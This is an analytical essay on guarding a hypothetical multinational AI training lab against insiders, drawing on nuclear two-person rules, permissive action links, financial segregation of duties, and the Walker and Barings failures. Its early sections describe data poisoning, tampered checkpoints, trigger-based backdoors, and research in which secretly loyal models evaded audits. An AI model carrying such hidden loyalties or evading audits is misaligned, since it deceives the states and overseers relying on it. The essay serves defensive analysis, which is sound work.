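# Two-person control and separation of duties in a multinational AI training project

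## The joint training pipeline and what one insider could change

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model about as capable as any in existence. Companies train these models today, and each company answers mainly to one government. A joint lab would be a single organisation, staffed and governed by several states, that trains one AI model. Such a lab would appeal to rivals because neither would have to race the other or guess what the other is building. But each would have to let the other's people work on a model it will later depend on.

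Any of those people could be an insider, meaning someone who uses legitimate access against the project, for a state or for other reasons. Nuclear forces, banks and software companies have long dealt with insiders, and they rely on two kinds of rule. Two-person control requires two authorised people to take part in the same act, each able to stop the other. Separation of duties assigns successive steps of a process to different people, so that no one can complete and conceal a wrong act alone. Nobody has tried either rule in a joint lab of rival states, because no such lab exists.

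In a hypothetical case, five member states, A to E, run a joint lab. A and B are rivals. C is allied with A, D is allied with B, and E is neutral. All five will use the finished model in their ministries and perhaps in their armed forces, and B's intelligence service wants the model to favor B over the others. One engineer at the lab is willing to help the service. How much that engineer can do depends on which part of the training process they work on.

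### From raw text to released weights

A data team first collects text, much of it from the public web, buys or commissions more, removes duplicates, and filters out spam and dangerous material. Engineers then set the mix, which is the proportions of code, science and each language in the training data. There is so much data that people read only a small fraction of it. B's engineer could add documents, loosen a filter to let certain documents through, or raise the share of a source that B controls. Each of these is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something its developers did not intend.

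Outsiders can poison training data too. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories in 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users could then get round the model's safety guardrails. Such an attack may need very little material (250 documents, in one experiment). Banerjee and Aarne also imagine a state doing this at scale, with operatives who steal the credentials of engineers at an AI company, learn from inside the network what the company's filters let through, and flood public repositories with such text. In the joint lab, B can skip most of these steps because its engineer may have written the filter.

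The next stage is the training run. Training code feeds the data to the model in batches and, after each batch, adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and suffice to run it. Researchers write this code. Infrastructure engineers keep it running on a large cluster of chips for weeks or months, and administrators can stop and restart jobs or overwrite checkpoints, the saved copies of the partly trained model. All of these people can change what the model learns without involving the data team. A few lines in the program that loads the data could add examples that were not in the dataset everyone inspected. An administrator could take a checkpoint, train it briefly on a private set of examples, and put it back under the same name.

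After this run, the model can continue text but is not yet very good at answering questions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations and on human preferences. Labellers, often contractors, compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, following a written guide. Another team uses those judgments to train a reward model, whose scores then steer the training of the main model. A single labeller has little influence, but whoever writes the guide has a great deal, because one sentence about how to treat territorial disputes could shift thousands of labels without any labeller doing anything wrong. Whoever trains the reward model has even more influence, since a small bonus for answers that suit B would affect the main model in every later round of training.

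Evaluators then test what the candidate can do, whether it refuses dangerous requests, and whether it treats some users differently from others. An evaluator cannot easily put a behaviour into the model but can let one go undetected by dropping a test or running a weak version of it. If the contents of the tests leak to B's training engineer, the engineer can choose hidden behaviour that the tests will never trigger.

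The last stage is the release of the weights, when someone copies them from the training cluster to the servers that will run the model, or to the member states. Few people need access at this stage, but any one of them could keep a copy or replace the approved file with a doctored one after the evaluators have finished. The test results would then be accurate only for the file that was replaced.

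These attacks leave traces in different places. Poisoned documents stay in the dataset, where somebody may find them later, and a rigged data loader stays in the code's history unless the insider can rewrite it. A swapped checkpoint may leave only a log entry, and the administrator who swapped it may also keep the log.

### Theft, backdoors and secret loyalties

Security specialists distinguish between a system's confidentiality and its integrity. Stealing a model breaches its confidentiality but leaves the original unchanged. Tampering breaches its integrity, and everyone else then runs the changed model. The relative importance of these threats differs between a joint lab and a company. If the founding agreement gives all five states a copy of the weights, B has little reason to steal one. If the weights must stay in a shared facility, a stolen copy would let B leave the project and continue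 alone. B could benefit from tampering under either arrangement, because A is going to use the model.

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They regard sabotage as fairly easy to catch, since a degraded model does badly on ordinary performance tests. They regard the crudest form of subversion, a general political slant, as fairly easy to catch too. Backdoors and secret loyalties are harder to catch.

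A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A coding model might write sound software everywhere except in files that contain a certain variable name, where it inserts a flaw that B knows how to exploit. B's agents in A's ministries then only have to get that name into the right files. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a version that requires two triggers at once. The second could be the name of a company or agency that internal tests are unlikely to mention, so the behaviour stays dormant during testing.

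A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to advance one actor's interests while hiding that disposition from everyone else. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls this actor the principal and lists a hostile state as one possibility. A standard backdoor ties one fixed trigger to one fixed behaviour, whereas a secretly loyal model would favour its principal across many situations, in ways the attacker may not have planned. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models did not yet have the awareness and agency to scheme for a principal in this full sense, but expected that this could change soon.

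A narrower form is already practical. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen-2.5-Instruct, to favour a particular politician. The model encouraged users to act on their extreme views when doing so would help this politician, and otherwise behaved as a normal assistant. It gave this encouragement in about 70 percent of the test conversations that met the condition, in at most 2.5 percent of those that did not, and in at most 1 percent of those about a different politician.

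Lamerton and Roger then audited the models from the outside, by questioning them and by prompting them in several ways to reveal themselves. When auditors did not know the principal, each of these techniques had a detection rate of zero, even if the auditors knew the condition that triggered the behaviour. Once they knew the principal, the best technique succeeded in 17 percent of attempts on one model, and most did much worse.

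That last result matters for a joint lab because its auditors would start with a short list of suspects. There are five member states, and A's auditors will suspect B first. Going by these figures, the list would help somewhat, but the auditors would still probably miss a loyalty on any given attempt. When Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned examples to an eighth or less of the training data, the loyalty survived, and auditors who knew the principal caught it in at most 3 percent of attempts.

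There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, well short of the frontier, and the auditors could only converse with it, while a joint lab's own auditors could also examine the weights. The attack also used a large training set of some 60,000 synthetic conversations, including many counter-examples in which the model refuses. Without the counter-examples, a model misfired in 22 percent of the conversations where the condition was absent. An ordinary backdoor, trained for comparison, needed fewer than a thousand examples. An engineer would have to get all of this data past colleagues, and it looks suspicious. When Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the training data for concern, it picked out poisoned conversations, though less precisely as the dilution increased. A loyalty expressed in blander ways, such as in trade advice,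 might be harder to spot in the data.

Still, in the experiment, the attack was easier to see in the training data than in the finished model's answers. If that holds for larger models, the five states cannot rely on inspecting the finished model and would have to control the actions that produce it.

### When the rival's agent is a colleague

A company that worries about foreign spies can screen applicants, ask its own government for help, watch for odd behaviour and, if necessary, call the police. These measures assume that the company and the government are working together against the spy. In the joint lab, B's engineer holds a valid pass because B nominated them and the other four states accepted the nomination, so B did not need to recruit an insider or steal a password to get access.

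Vetting does not help much, because a government vets people for loyalty to itself. When B certifies that its engineer is reliable, it is certifying the loyalty to B that A fears. A could ask to vet B's staff, but it would have few records to go on, and B would be unlikely to hand over its files. Punishment does not deter in the usual way either, because B's courts might deal severely with an engineer who sold secrets to A but are unlikely to punish one who tampered with the model on B's orders.

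Existing labs have not solved this, and mostly have not claimed to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets security standards in numbered levels according to its models' capabilities. In its 2025 policy, the standard for the third level, ASL-3, did not cover state-compromised insiders, meaning employees working for a foreign state. Labs revise these policies often, so this exclusion may have changed since, but it was defensible for a company that chooses its own staff. A joint lab could not make the same exclusion, because its employees would ordinarily include people working for foreign states.

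Guidance for labs also covers theft more fully than tampering. RAND, an American research institute, has published a framework for protecting model weights, whose top level, SL5, is meant for threats from the most capable states. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity. They recommend access controls, logs that nobody can alter, programmes against insider threats, audits of data and models, and close monitoring of models in use, but they consider all of these underdeveloped. They address their advice to the United States government, on behalf of American labs. They assume there is an authority that everyone in the lab accepts, but the five states would first have to create one.

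### How likely a joint lab is

Several groups have proposed multinational AI projects. In 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues, outlined a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would build leading systems and spread access to them. The same year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC, a consortium that would develop the most advanced AI while everyone else stopped. In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI", a European-led laboratory open to trusted partner countries. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, modelled their proposal on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States founded with mostly Western partners in 1964.

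Most plans for multinational AI projects assume that the members are allies, who already have arrangements the project can use, such as mutual recognition of security clearances and some confidence that a partner would prosecute a spy. MAGIC is harder to staff this way because it would be a worldwide monopoly, which makes little sense unless the main rivals join, and their staff would then have to work together.

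The United States and China, the rivals that matter most here, have so far not gone beyond talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports China's commerce ministry as saying that the two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States. Later in September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a further round of dialogue, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council as placing it "in November 2026".

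It is unclear whether that exchange took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was looking ahead to a dialogue in Shenzhen that would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks but mentions no session of the dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin published a commentary by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "what the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next"), with a caption that still described the dialogue as set for November. No report found so far records that the dialogue met or that the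 incident channel is working.

Abiri suggested that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to the training pipeline, though still far from a shared one. Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), reported that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American labs must keep their technological lead, and in the same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. A joint lab would require both countries to pool the chips and expertise that the United States is now trying to keep from China.

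## How the nuclear two-person rule, permissive action links and segregation of duties work

If rival states founded a joint lab, they could base its controls on existing ones. The US Air Force has long had rules about who may work next to a nuclear weapon, and accountants have rules about who may handle a payment. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have turned the ideas behind both into definitions that software can enforce.

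### The nuclear two-person rule

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (Instruction 91-104, 2013) used to set out the general rules. ("Surety" is the military's word for safety, security and control together.) They were meant to ensure that no one acting alone could perform an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a weapon, its delivery system or certain critical parts. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) replaced that instruction. As amended in 2022, it keeps nearly all of the procedure but aims only to "minimize and detect" opportunities for such acts. Similarly, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines "prevent" as making an event less likely, without absolute assurance.

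Each unit first identifies its no-lone zones, the areas where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Guards then limit entry to these zones. The rule also applies to the guards, and a guard at the door cannot serve as the second person for someone working inside. A visitor without the right qualifications may enter only with a full two-person team as escort.

A team member must meet five conditions:

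- hold certification under a programme that screens people for reliability and keeps reviewing them
- know the surety requirements of the task
- be able to promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure
- have completed nuclear surety training
- have an assignment to that particular task.

The two-person rule depends mainly on each person's ability to detect a wrong act by the other. A clerk cannot guard against a technician tampering with a cable, because the clerk cannot tell tampering from repair. A team member who notices a wrong act must take immediate steps to stop it, and then report it. The Air Force admits some foreign nationals to these teams, but it does not let two people with only interim certification form one.

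A violation occurs when a lone person in the zone has had the opportunity to tamper, whether or not they did. The U.S. Air Force now defines opportunity as the time and physical proximity needed to do the damage. This lets one member of a team of three or more use a lavatory inside the zone, provided it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where their colleague is. The same standard would suit a joint lab, because A's staff would find it much easier to report that B's engineer had been alone with a checkpoint than to accuse a rival of sabotage.

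Personnel may deviate from the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. Under the current instruction, the unit must report the event, and war-plan exercises do not count as emergencies. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), which cover the Minuteman III, allow deviations in an emergency but never the use of a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. A joint lab would need a similar exception for a fire in the data centre or a training run that is failing overnight. The exception would have to be narrow, because an insider who wants to be alone with the model weights has a reason to stage an emergency.

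The Air Force also uses seals, because people cannot watch everything all the time. A wire runs through a switch, cover or handle, and a seal closes the wire. Some seals are made of soft material that a crimping tool stamps with a distinctive mark, while others lock permanently and carry a unique serial number. The rules for seals combine two-person control with separation of duties. Only a two-person team may install a seal or verify that it is intact, and the people who store and account for unused seals must not be the people who install them. If two corrupt installers opened a panel together, they would need a fresh seal to hide it, and the storekeepers would then be one short. During certain maintenance work at missile launch centres, the team receives its seals daily, keeps no spares on site, and confirms each serial number with someone elsewhere.

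For missiles, the Air Force also guards against two people acting together. No individual, courier team or installation team may have access at one time to a combination of codes and coding devices that would reveal how to enable or launch a weapon. Two officers staff each launch control centre, and both must authenticate an order before they begin a launch. One may sleep on duty, but not at certain times, such as when the container holding the authentication materials is unlocked. Normally at least two centres monitor each silo and can inhibit a launch from it. If only one centre sends a launch command, a timer of at least 30 minutes gives the other crews time to notice and block it.

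Knowledge can also disqualify a person. The U.S. Department of Defense bars anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information, which covers ways to bypass a weapon's safeguards, from teams that could reach a weapon. A similar rule covers check numbers, which show whether a missile's computer memory is correct. Someone who has seen the expected number for a silo may not enter that silo until the missile's own computer has produced the number and the crew has verified it, presumably because a person who knew the number could rig altered memory to return it. A joint lab could apply the check-number rule to the digital fingerprints of its checkpoints. The Sigma 14 rule would be harder to copy, because the people who know most about planting backdoors are also best able to spot them.

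### Permissive action links

The two-person rule does little to stop a host army that decides to seize the weapon. When the United States began placing nuclear weapons with the forces of its NATO allies in the late 1950s, it relied at first on physical custody and, for some missiles, on dual keys. For the Thor missiles in Britain, a British officer held the launch key and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead. Either government could prevent a nuclear strike by ordering its officer not to turn the key. But both keys and the American officer were at the same base, within reach of the host's forces.

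Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in late 1960 returned worried about who controlled the nuclear weapons there. Chet Holifield, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, said in a closed hearing (1962) that the Americans had in practice turned the weapons over to friendly nations and kept only a "token custody". Some host governments looked unstable, and he feared espionage, sabotage or what he called a "Colonel's Revolt". The physicist Harold Agnew, a consultant to the committee, had suggested an electronic device whose master control would stay with the Americans.

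President Kennedy also wondered whether the arrangements in Europe complied with American law, which restricted the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted further deliveries to the allies until there were plans to fit the weapons with locks.

Kennedy approved the locks on 6 June 1962 in National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It covered every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those with American units. The attached advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, lists four things such a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

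1. stop a single psychotic individual
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control
3. stop American or allied forces from using the weapons without authority during a crisis or in battle
4. make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing measures partly achieved the first. He wrote that the last would require a mechanism that destroyed the weapon if anyone tried to bypass the lock. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the locks, lists enemy states, terrorists and rogue American troops among the threats they address, but says America's allies were the original motivation.

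A permissive action link is a lock on a nuclear weapon that the people holding the weapon can open only with a code from a higher authority. The 1962 version for aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles was an electromechanical switch that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. Where engineers could not easily fit one, they planned to put a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Later models lock up after a limited number of wrong codes.

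Under dual keys, an ally could arm the weapon by persuading or overpowering the American at the base. With a permissive action link, the people at the base couldn't arm it even if they all agreed to, because none of them has the code. They could try to take the weapon apart, but that takes time and expertise, and the people who hold the code can use the time to respond.

This protection depends on where the code is. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it, down to the American custodian beside the weapon, but that giving it to the custodian would return both readiness and control to what they were before the lock. Commanders had a reason to want the code nearby. General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Holifield's committee that losing a headquarters or communications in a nuclear war could leave American forces with weapons they could not fire.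 Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the Air Force had the same fear and so kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a missile, which does not rule out that the code was set to eight zeros.

Unlike dual keys, the link is also one-sided, because it protected the United States from its allies but not the reverse. Italy, for example, wanted control over the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory, which it could not have when only Americans held the code. The allies accepted this because the weapons were American. Member states that had jointly paid for a model would have less reason to accept it. If A held the only code that released the weights, the other four would be in the position of the NATO hosts. They could instead divide the code so that a quorum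 of states had to supply their parts, but then nobody would hold the authority that a permissive action link presupposes. In the American system, the president holds that authority and alone may order the use of nuclear weapons. The launch crew checks that an order is genuine but has no procedure for judging whether it is wise.

### Segregation of duties in finance

Nuclear controls concentrate on a few catastrophic acts. A finance department handles thousands of routine transactions, so it would be impractical to have two people watch each other enter every invoice. Accountants instead rely on separation of duties, which they call segregation of duties, and usually split a transaction into authorising, executing, recording and reconciling.

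Suppose the joint lab owes a labelling contractor $80,000. A project manager compares the invoice with the contract and the delivered labels, and authorises payment. A treasury clerk, who can instruct the bank but cannot approve invoices, makes the payment. A bookkeeper, who has no access to the bank account, records it in the ledger. At the end of the month, another colleague gets the statement directly from the bank and reconciles it line by line with the ledger.

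The steps are separate because someone who controlled two of them could steal money or hide a loss. A manager who could also instruct the bank could invent a contractor and pay it. A clerk who also kept the ledger could send $80,000 to a private account and enter it as labelling costs. A bookkeeper who also did the reconciling could hide missing money for months as a "timing difference". Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after it let one trader both make deals and run the office that settled them.

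Each person in this chain leaves a record, and a later person compares it with something the earlier one did not control, so nobody has to watch anybody else. This is cheap and suits a large volume of work, but much of the protection comes after the event. The $80,000 may be gone for weeks before the reconciliation shows it. A company can then sue, claim on its insurance or write off the loss, but finding out at the end of the month is much less useful if somebody has released a doctored model to five governments.

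The reconciliation also relies on an outside record, the bank's statement, which is good evidence because the bank has no interest in helping the clerk. Model training has no obvious equivalent. The lab could log every batch of data that the training code reads and have someone compare the log with the approved dataset, which would expose a data loader that added its own examples. But the log would come from the lab's own cluster, whose administrators might be able to alter it.

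Even perfect segregation of duties checks only that the steps agree with one another. If the manager approves a genuine invoice for biased labels, the clerk will pay it, the bookkeeper will record it and the reconciliation will balance. For the same reason, separating the steps of preference labelling would not reveal that the labellers' guide was biased.

### The same ideas in software

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the two-key idea into computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which is still a standard reference for its list of design principles. One of these, separation of privilege, holds that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. Different people, organisations or programs can keep the two keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder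 gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples. Their principle covers mistakes as well as treachery, which may help in a joint lab, where it would be more polite to present a control as a guard against error.

David Clark and David Wilson drew on accounting in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military computer security was mostly about keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about whether their records were correct. In their model, users can change important data only by running approved programs, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another, much as double-entry bookkeeping requires every change to balance. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, program and data. Someone must check that the list respects separation of duties, and every program must write to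 a log that users can add to but not edit.

Clark and Wilson also required that whoever certifies a program, or changes the list of who may run it, must not have the right to run it. In the joint lab, the approved training dataset would be protected data and the filter an approved program. B's engineer might run the filter, but could not rewrite it and then certify the new version. This would close one of the easier routes to poisoned data, provided that whoever certified the filter understood it. Clark and Wilson conceded that collusion defeats separation of duties, and suggested choosing the people for each task at random so that conspirators could not count on being paired.

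Separation can be static or dynamic. Under static separation, a person's role is fixed in advance, so somebody who writes training code never approves any. Under dynamic separation, the same engineer may write one change and approve another, but may never do both for the same change. Static separation is simpler to check, because an auditor can read the list of roles before any work starts. But it needs more staff, and approvers who no longer write code can slowly lose touch with it. Dynamic separation keeps reviewers in practice but requires a reliable record of who did what. It also makes it easier for two engineers to agree to approve each other's changes without proper review.

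Ninghui Li, Ziad Bizri and Mahesh Tripunitara gave the static version a general form in *On Mutually Exclusive Roles and Separation-of-Duty* (2004). Their rule is that no group of fewer than k users may together hold all the permissions a task requires. No single person can complete the task if k is 2, and no pair can if k is 3.

Suppose changing the released model takes four permissions: to edit the training code, approve the edit, start a run and sign the release. A's engineer can edit code and start runs. B has one engineer who can edit and approve, and another who can start runs and sign. E's officer can only sign. Nobody holds all four permissions, so this arrangement satisfies the rule for k = 2. But B's two engineers, who work for the same government, hold all four between them.

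A joint lab has to apply the definition to states as well as to individual users. It can do so by pooling the permissions of everyone a state has nominated and treating the state as one user. B then fails the test for k = 2. If A and C are close allies, the lab might also want to treat them together as one user, though both would presumably object.

Li and colleagues proved that checking the rule is computationally hard in general (coNP-complete). This should not be much of a problem for a single lab, since with 50 staff and k = 3, a program has only 1,225 pairs to try. A bigger problem is that the result is only as accurate as the list of permissions. An administrator who can grant permissions effectively has all of them, and an engineer who can overwrite a checkpoint does not need permission to edit the code. All approvals also count the same in the check, whether the signatory studied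 the change for a day or clicked without reading it.

### What each control takes for granted

All of these controls depend on assumptions about the people and the task being true. The table compares the controls on four such assumptions.

| Control | Loyal partners | Competent partners | A trusted authority above them | An act that can be seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear two-person rule | Yes; screening selects for loyalty, and at least one of the pair must be loyal | Yes; each must promptly detect a wrong act | Yes; commanders choose the team and punish violations | Yes, while it happens |
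| Dual keys | Only to their own governments | Barely; each must know whether their own government has given the order | One above each key holder, none above both | Yes; turning a key is simple and obvious |
| Permissive action link | No, as regards the people holding the weapon | Barely; they need only enter a code | Yes; everything depends on whoever holds the code | No, but use must be impossible without the lock |
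| Segregation of duties in finance | Mostly; two people who collude can defeat it | Yes, each for their own step | Yes; owners, auditors and courts | Not at the time, but it must leave a record that others can compare |
| The k-user rule in software | Fewer than k disloyal users | Not part of the definition | Yes; someone assigns the permissions | No, but every route to the act must need the listed permissions |

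These controls assume a trusted authority, and that is the assumption a joint lab most clearly fails to meet. An Air Force team answers to a commander, and a dishonest clerk can end up in court, but the five states have no authority above them.

The lack of a shared loyalty is less damaging. Each state vets its staff for loyalty to itself, but the main threat to paired control is usually collusion, and engineers from A and B have less reason to collude than two colleagues from the same country. Dual-key systems made use of this. The British and American officers did not have to trust each other, since each only had to obey their own government.

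Dual keys seem a natural model for rivals when both sides can see and understand the act being authorized. Releasing the weights meets this condition fairly well because it is a single step at a known moment, although the signatories would still need to know that the file was the one the evaluators had tested. Most of the work before release meets it poorly. For example, a partner can watch an engineer add 250 documents to a dataset without knowing how they will affect the model.

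Competence is the only assumption the lab could meet by hiring and training. But if A is ahead of B in AI, B's signatories can't catch A's tricks until they understand the work about as well as A's engineers do. A's engineers are the people best placed to teach them, and A may decide not to let them.

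## How dual control failed at Barings, at Minot and in the Walker spy ring

The US Navy, the British bank Barings and the US Air Force all had rules to stop one person, or one mistake, from doing serious damage. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, still sold cipher keys to the Soviet Union for about seventeen years, with the help of people he recruited. Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings, hid his losses for more than two years and ruined the bank in 1995. In August 2007, an Air Force crew flew six nuclear warheads across the United States without knowing it, and nobody missed the warheads for about 36 hours.

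Dual control failed differently in each case. Walker could be alone with the keys, so no second person could see what he did. Leeson held two jobs that were meant for different people, who would check each other's work. Minot Air Force Base had many people assigned to check, but each relied on the others to do it. A joint lab could make any of these mistakes, and fixing one would do little to prevent the other two.

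### The Walker spy ring

A cipher machine scrambles a message according to a key, and anyone with the same machine and key can unscramble it. The Navy changed its keys daily and printed them on lists and cards, which Walker had clearance to handle. According to USNI News (2014), he was a watch officer at a Navy headquarters in October 1967 when he photocopied a document and pocketed the copy.

Walker lost his access when he retired in 1976, but by then Jerry Whitworth was supplying him. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* describes Walker and Whitworth, a friend who was also a Navy communications specialist, as the key members of a ring that included Walker's brother and son. Judge Robert Boochever's opinion in Whitworth's appeal against his conviction dates the alleged sales through Walker to between 1975 and 1984. Prosecutors said Whitworth was paid more than $332,000, according to the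 press report *Whitworth Spy Trial to Open*. A US counterintelligence history reproduced by Cipher Machines and Cryptology estimates that the ring exposed about a million messages.

A month after Walker's arrest in 1985, the US Defense Secretary appointed the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices. Its report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), sets out the department's general rules for Top Secret documents. Offices tracked the documents with receipts, serial numbers and inventories, and copying one required permission from the office that had produced it. When someone destroyed a document, two witnesses had to sign a certificate, but many parts of the department ignored this rule.

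The witness rule required two people only when a document was destroyed. Until then, a cleared person could be alone with the document and a photocopier. The commission was describing the rules of 1985 and did not give the Navy's own rules for handling keys, so this only approximates what Walker faced in 1967. The department also used to require people with access to cipher material to obtain a special authorisation and sign a statement of their responsibilities. It dropped that programme as too burdensome in 1975, when Walker had already been selling keys for about eight years.

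The control failed when Walker copied the key lists. Heath (2005), a US Army major who wrote her master's thesis on the case, concluded that the Navy's audits could not detect illicit copying even in theory. An audit could confirm that every key list was still in the safe, and Walker's were. She also found that far too many people had access and that many organisations shared responsibility for security.

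Former Navy communicators objected to parts of the thesis in comments on a blog post by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2005). Several said that Heath had confused the machine for broadcasts to the fleet with one for two-way messages. She had, but the error hardly affects her point about copying, since Walker sold keys for both machines.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which was responsible for the security of American ciphers, did not know about Walker but had reason to worry about stolen keys. According to a declassified NSA history released by the National Archives, the agency learned that the KGB had set up a department to recruit foreign code clerks, and an internal study concluded that keys were highly vulnerable. The NSA also worried that the Navy sent so many messages through its machines that an enemy might break the cipher by analysis. Its technicians began designing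 an extra circuit board to prevent this, but the board would not have stopped someone who already had the key.

Walker was exposed by his former wife, Barbara, who contacted the FBI in November 1984, and not by any control. The bureau at first did nothing, because she was an admitted alcoholic, but agents in Norfolk, Virginia, took her more seriously and asked the NSA to look at Walker's personnel file. The FBI later tapped his phones and followed him to a country road in Maryland, where he left a package of classified papers by a telephone pole on 19 May 1985. Agents arrested him early the next morning.

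The Navy first responded by cutting the number of people with access to classified material and beginning random briefcase checks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*. That November, the commission recommended that nobody work alone where Top Secret material was in use or stored, unless the head of their organisation granted a waiver. It also suggested several ways to control photocopiers, including requiring two people to be present during copying.

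The Navy adopted two-person integrity for keys, a rule that nobody may ever be alone with protected material or equipment, so even the custodian of the keys could no longer get at them alone. The direct evidence that this was a response to Walker is thin. A retired Navy cryptologist recalled in a comment on Schneier's blog that the rule followed Walker's arrest. Each station divided its staff into two groups, one with the combination to an outer lock and the other with the combination to an inner lock. Someone from each group had to be available at all times, which he called "a scheduling nightmare".

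Two-person integrity, a later rule, would have made Walker's crime harder, because he would have needed the cooperation of whoever the Navy put on watch with him. The people he recruited were a friend and two relatives, whom he had chosen and had time to persuade. He was good at recruiting, so the crime would still have been possible under the rule.

In a joint lab, the equivalent would be an administrator from B who is alone on the night shift and copies a checkpoint to a computer outside the lab. In the morning, every checkpoint would still be in place and every digital fingerprint would match. The lab has one advantage over the Navy, because a frontier model is an enormous file and the lab can limit and log how much data leaves the building. Its disadvantage is that B needs to copy the finished weights only once, while Walker and Whitworth had to keep going back because the Navy's keys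 expired each day, and each visit was another chance to catch them.

### Barings

Leeson ran trading at Barings' futures business in Singapore. He also ran its back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades, so the clerks who reconciled his records with the exchange's statements answered to him.

Leeson put his losses in an account numbered 88888. The Herald reported that he hid this account from managers in London, sent falsified reports, and made false trades and accounting entries. Suppose that 88888 had lost £1 million. Leeson could have it buy contracts from one of the bank's regular accounts at inflated prices, so that the regular account gained £1 million and the loss in 88888 grew to £2 million. Managers in London would see a £1 million profit, although the bank had lost £1 million.

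Leeson still needed cash to cover the losses, because an exchange demands it from anyone whose positions are losing money, and he got it by asking London. According to The Independent, Barings sent Singapore £760 million, more than twice the bank's capital. Head office could therefore have checked Leeson's story against the amount it had sent. The government's statement to the House of Lords on the official inquiry (Hansard, 1995) says that some information about the hidden account was also available in London, but that nobody analysed it.

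In August 1994, before the collapse, Barings' internal auditors recommended that Leeson stop supervising the back office. Managers held high-level meetings from October, The Independent reported, but did not act. The auditors had seen that the arrangement would allow fraud but had not discovered Leeson's, and he appeared to be making a great deal of money. The inquiry thought that managers should have found profits of that size suspicious.

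It was also unclear who was supposed to act. Barings staff reported to more than one manager in a matrix structure. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* quotes the inquiry's finding that no manager accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities between October 1993 and 1 January 1995. The same could easily happen in a joint lab, where an engineer sent by B would have a team leader at the lab and a superior at home, and each might assume that the other was supervising.

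The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that the bank's managers, its internal and external auditors and its regulators all failed to notice the unauthorised trading for more than two years. The government told the House of Commons that the inquiry believed more thorough tests by the external auditors in London would probably have shown how poorly Singapore had justified its requests for money (Hansard, 1995). Traders on the floor in Singapore knew that much of the supposed profit was fictitious, but that knowledge did not reach anyone who would act on it.

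Leeson left Singapore on 23 February 1995, and his colleagues then found the losses, which totalled £827 million. Barings collapsed within days, and the Dutch group ING bought it for £1. The inquiry, as quoted by The Independent, blamed "a failure of management and other internal controls of the most basic kind". Leeson's lawyer objected that the investigators had never spoken to his client. That limits what they could establish about Leeson's motives, but the facts about the auditors' recommendation and his two jobs do not depend on his testimony.

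The same failure could occur in the joint lab if one engineer from B wrote the program that loads training data and also maintained the script that compares what the program has read with the approved dataset. The engineer could add a folder of 250 poisoned documents and set the script to ignore it. Every morning, the other four states would receive a report showing a perfect match. The lab could fix this without hiring anyone by having an engineer from A maintain the script, provided that B's engineer could not alter the log that the script reads.

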